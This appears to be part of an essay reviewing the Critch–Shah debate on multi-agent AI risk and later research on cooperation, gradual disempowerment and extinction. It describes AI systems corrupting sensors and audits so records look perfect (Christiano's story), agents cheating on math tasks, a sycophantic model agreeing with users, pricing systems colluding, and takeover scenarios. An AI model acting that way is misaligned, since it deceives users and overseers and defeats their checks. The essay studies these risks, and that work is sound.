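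They also drew different lessons from it. Christiano expected that people would have to give up very little to preserve human values unless single/single alignment turned out to be hard. He therefore thought alignment research was the easiest way to reduce that sacrifice, because an owner who can trust a system unsupervised doesn't need the meetings. Critch thought failures to coordinate would add a large sacrifice of their own, and he wanted more researchers to work on how companies and countries could agree to keep humans in control.

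### Would the major powers stop it?

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that an unregulated race would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. These powers are few enough to make a bargain feasible, and they could slow down without falling behind smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match them.

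Shah was confident in institutions and argued that alignment would help them. Critch replied that the danger might never become obvious enough for leaders to act. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one, a faction begins to put business efficiency first, in steps too small to make both cultures' leaders meet. That culture pulls ahead, and the other copies it to keep up. By the time anyone wants to restrain the factions in both cultures, they are too strong. The AI systems stay aligned with their owners, but the owners no longer care about keeping humanity alive.

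The weakest part of Critch's case was his explanation of why the factions would win. Christiano didn't see why they should, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for influence too. Critch thought groups with simple, shared values might coordinate better, so the production-focused parts of each culture would cooperate with one another and overwhelm both cultures. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that freely shared its know-how with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies already do that, and such deals don't explain why companies would overpower their owners.

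The most convincing story of aligned systems failing together came from another commenter, who adapted one of Critch's war scenarios. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. A war then starts and moves too fast for anyone to stop. Intent alignment doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a system's motives, not its competence. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much, and thought an AI powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might assume a system was good at this because it was good at so much else.

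Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, ending in extinction this century, at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power or system at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harms and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. Shah could have cited this pressure from governments in support of his own view.

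The two estimates don't separate failures of coordination from failures of alignment. A race might be deadly mainly because it leads companies to release misaligned systems. Critch's 10 per cent would include such a catastrophe, even though alignment research could have prevented it. Shulman thought competition was dangerous for this reason, and that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks even if they had aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

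### Shah and Critch in 2021

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, people no longer understand the factories and weapons that AI designs, so they judge them by results. When a system cheats, for example by putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, developers add more checks and penalties. Each repair works, but eventually the machines run the sensors and audits too. In the end they corrupt the sensors, and the records look perfect while people are dead or powerless. Christiano presents this as a failure of alignment, since the systems are trying to produce good reports rather than good outcomes. But competition also matters, because no country dares to stop the machines alone for fear of becoming militarily irrelevant.

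Shah discussed the two stories together in a draft for his newsletter, which he posted under Critch's story. He found both to be reasonable descriptions of one way things could go wrong. He thought each required failures of both coordination and alignment, so fixing either failure, or making it much less severe, would make the stories implausible. His best guess was that, other things being equal, technical researchers should favour intent alignment on the margin. He thought this mattered less for any one person than which subject interested them more.

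Critch agreed that the stories needed both failures, and agreed emphatically about personal interest. He complained that whenever he said alignment was not the most valuable thing to work on, people thought he was telling them to stop working on it. He only wanted more researchers to work on coordination, which almost nobody concerned with existential risk was doing, and wondered whether he should just ask the field to encourage both kinds of work. Christiano thought the misunderstanding was partly Critch's fault. Earlier in the discussion, Critch had written that the best use of an additional researcher was not to make alignment easier or cheaper.

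Shah said he had never thought Critch was telling him to change jobs. He had argued because he thought Critch was telling many readers something false about an important subject. But their conversations had since persuaded him that it was not very important to settle which kind of work most needed the next researcher, and he no longer felt the same urge to reply.

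## What later research and events show about the dispute

In 2020 and 2021, Shah and Critch had to argue from stories, analogies and rough percentages, because hardly any general-purpose AI agents were acting for different people and dealing with one another. Researchers can now put such agents together and observe how they interact.

### When every agent serves its own user

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure in groups of AI agents, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. All three could occur in the earlier holiday example, where every traveller and every hotel has its own assistant.

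- Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. Ana and her friends all want to travel in the same week, but their assistants book different ones.
- Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The assistants hold so many rooms "just in case" that everyone pays more.
- Collusion means that agents cooperate when people want them to compete. The hotels' pricing systems learn to keep prices high, although no hotel asked them to.

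Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely: private information, networks that spread errors, competition that rewards bad behaviour, feedback loops, promises that nobody can trust, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and new opportunities for attackers. Critch's production web depends mostly on competition, since companies that keep consulting humans fall behind those that don't.

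Hammond and colleagues, citing ARCHES, write that conflict can still break out when every agent is aligned with its own user, because the users may want different things. Shah had already conceded this in 2020. He and Critch disagreed about how dangerous such conflicts would be and who would deal with them, and the taxonomy that Hammond and colleagues provide can't settle either question. Hammond and colleagues call for new tests of how likely and how severe the risks are.

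*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which players can gain by letting one another down. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does, but two defectors each get half of what they would have got by both cooperating.

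The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

They then added rules that might make cooperation worthwhile. The table gives average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that score best.

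| Added rule | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Players meet the same partner repeatedly | 59 | 99 |
| Players change partners and see each new partner's record | 32 | not calculated |
| The same, with the records of past partners too | 23 | not calculated |
| Players can let a mediator with a published plan move for them | 70 | 100 |
| Players can agree payments that depend on their moves | 80 | 100 |

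Repeated play can encourage cooperation because a betrayed partner can retaliate. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each. A player who always defects against a partner who never forgives can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of four more, or 7 in all. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every type of rule they tested can make cooperation a rational choice, but universal defection remains a possible outcome.

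Each agent followed its instructions by trying to get as many points as it could, so the experiment supports Critch's claim that loyal systems can produce bad results together. It also gives some support to Shah, because the most successful rules resemble ordinary institutions such as contracts. In these games, competition between models made results worse when there were no added rules but better when players could use contracts, mediators or repeated play, so it did not always wear away good behaviour, as Critch had feared it would.

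These games are very different from a scenario that ends in human extinction. They have two or three players, who can all vote on the contract, and the experimenters enforce every contract automatically. In the production web, companies could make good contracts with one another and still use up farmland that other people need. The instruction to maximise points also leaves out most of what a real owner wants, including staying alive.

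Other experiments have given groups of agents a renewable resource to share. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which summarizes earlier work, most groups in one such test, GovSim, failed to preserve the resource. Stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models sometimes fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by it. This weakens Kosoy's suggestion that aligned systems would work out how to cooperate by themselves, but doesn't rule it out, since people could train systems specifically to cooperate.

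*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people who had played a repeated cooperation game on a network. The agents could reproduce the group's overall pattern of cooperation without reproducing how individuals behaved or how they adapted to their neighbours. This is a reason to be careful with all such results, because a simulation can match the overall pattern for the wrong reasons and may stop matching people once conditions change.

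### What alignment and governance leave over

Shah is the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan defines AGI as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues identify four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. In a footnote, they place most harms from the multi/multi failures in ARCHES in this category. Their examples include a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities,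 for which they cite Critch's 2021 post.

They then leave structural risks out of the plan. They write that this category is much bigger than the others and that each risk often needs its own solution. AI developers can do less about these risks because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. Deciding what counts as a solution may also require a wider political debate. They call the problems serious but say their examples may or may not amount to severe harm.

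They expect alignment research to help anyway. If developers can train models towards any target, regulators can hold those models to loosely worded standards. Shah made much the same argument in 2020, when he objected to Critch's low scores for preference learning and robustness.

The possibility of rapid AI progress fits badly with this division of labour. Shah and colleagues write that structural risks build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. But they also think AI may speed up its own development so much that people have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. For technical safety, they propose letting AI do more of the safety work. Legislators could use AI too, but they would still have to negotiate and vote at a human pace. Shah's 2020 reply to Krueger left out this middle case, in which progress is fast but has no sudden jump.

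*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, makes a longer argument that alignment is not enough. It argues that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state by replacing human labour and thought. People would lose some of the control they exercise by voting and choosing what to buy, and they would also lose the influence that comes from being needed. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, and without economic importance they find it harder to make the government listen.

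Another co-author, David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

Like ARCHES, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a disaster that no single system or person has to intend. But ARCHES deliberately covers only extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. Their argument also doesn't depend on human fragility, because institutions could stop serving people even if the air stayed breathable.

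The most detailed objection concerns who would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But it argues that humans own the capital now and will keep owning it by default, so they will receive the income, and aligned systems can invest it for them. It adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them heavily.

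All this may leave most people powerless, but it would make a few owners and officials very powerful. The author finds it hard to see how those few would lose control too, since they would number only in the dozens and honest AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

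This is close to what Christiano and Shulman told Critch in 2021, and it identifies a real gap in the argument. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors expected legal rights for AI to be the most important weak point and the first to give way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story that fills the gap in this way. In its unintentional scenario, people befriend their household robots, and some countries give the robots legal rights. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve.

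This scenario explains better than the production web did how humans might lose their property. The process would also be easier to stop, because giving robots the vote is a public decision and a legislature can refuse to do it. Critch and Tsimerman don't present the scenario as inevitable, and it is one of five routes in their taxonomy. The other four begin with states, institutions, individuals or AI itself intending to kill.

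Another commenter on LessWrong questioned Christiano's view that the owners' deaths were a sign that their systems weren't really serving them. The commenter pointed out that people's wishes conflict, and that someone may want to avoid a catastrophe but also not want to make trouble or question a cherished belief. A system that respects the second wish may be following its user's preferences as well as possible, even if the user dies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to strengthen the opposing case by describing a similar situation where most people choose AI that plays down the danger, which would make honest advisers less of a safeguard.

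In June 2026, Google DeepMind began to fund research on multi-agent AI safety, part of what its 2025 plan had left out. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers worldwide, offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The largest grants are $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

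The funders' reasoning for the call is much like that of ARCHES. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that most groups of agents today work for a single person or organisation, but that agents belonging to different owners are starting to interact. It concludes that focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is "insufficient".

Shah spoke about these risks to Will Douglas Heaven for an article that month, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*. The article reports his view that agents which act without human oversight and follow other agents' instructions create a whole new class of risk. This brings Shah closer to Critch on whether multi-agent safety needs technical research. It doesn't show that he now thinks the danger is greater than misalignment, because a new class of risk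 can be large or small. An agent that obeys a stranger's agent may also be failing its own user, which is partly an alignment problem.

On this second question, the evidence moderately favours Critch and Krueger. Experiments such as *CoopEval* show that the choice of rules matters a great deal and that researchers can compare rules before anyone relies on them. It is much less clear whether this work is needed to prevent extinction, since neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Critch's newer story fully explains why the people in power would let extinction happen.

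### Incentives and the pace of change

Critch expected commercial incentives to lead companies to solve single/single alignment. Shah and Krueger were less sure, and so far the evidence supports their doubts. Shah and colleagues still called misalignment an open problem in 2025. In one of their examples, users told a model whether they liked an argument and then asked it to judge the argument. The model agreed with the user 80 per cent of the time, possibly because people had rated its answers more highly during training when the answers matched their own views. Customers may like a model that flatters them instead of helping them, so a company can have a commercial reason to sell one.

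The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another failure, in which some of the 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematics problems began to cheat. The agents all worked for the same experimenters, so conflicting owners can't explain the cheating. One can also read these cases more hopefully, since researchers found the faults and companies have good reason to fix any that customers notice. But customers may not notice every fault, and few complain when a model tells them they are right.

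Shah said in 2019 that he would worry more about races between AI developers if they disagreed about whether the risk was real. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, described roughly that situation when he resigned in September 2026. According to TechSpot (2026), he said many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is one former employee's account, so it can't establish what the companies believe. If it is accurate, the developers neither agree about the danger nor trust one another, and two of Shah's reasons for expecting caution don't hold.

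Coxon's resignation also showed that the public can react. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it turned an obscure debate among researchers into a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out this sort of reaction. He argues that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People have organised many times to resist a technology or change its course.

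Jedlička's argument gives some support to Shah's expectation that people will act, but Jedlička doesn't predict that they will act well. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause sudden and severe social conflict. Shah was counting on a calmer response from the regulators and officials who already maintain the water supply.

There is less evidence that governments can act in time. Shah and colleagues mention that in 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This fits Shulman's view that great powers can agree when a danger is obvious and would hurt them both. But the statement covers a single military decision that neither government had much reason to give to a machine, and slowing a profitable industry would be harder.

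In December 2025, Shah still expected people to see problems coming, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. He acknowledged some risk that methods that work now will fail once AI is powerful enough to take over, but thought researchers could already work on the underlying difficulties. He says in the transcript *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that his team usually plans three months to five years ahead. That may suit a laboratory that can change its methods quickly, but governments took more than a decade to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists found that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

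In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually through disempowerment. He now runs the non-profit Evitable and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He would rely mainly on governments to enforce it, above all those of the United States and China, and has suggested ending the production of advanced AI chips, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

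In his 2020 review of ARCHES, Shah suggested that people could simply agree never to build AI capable of causing extinction. Krueger is now campaigning for something close to that agreement, because he believes other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.
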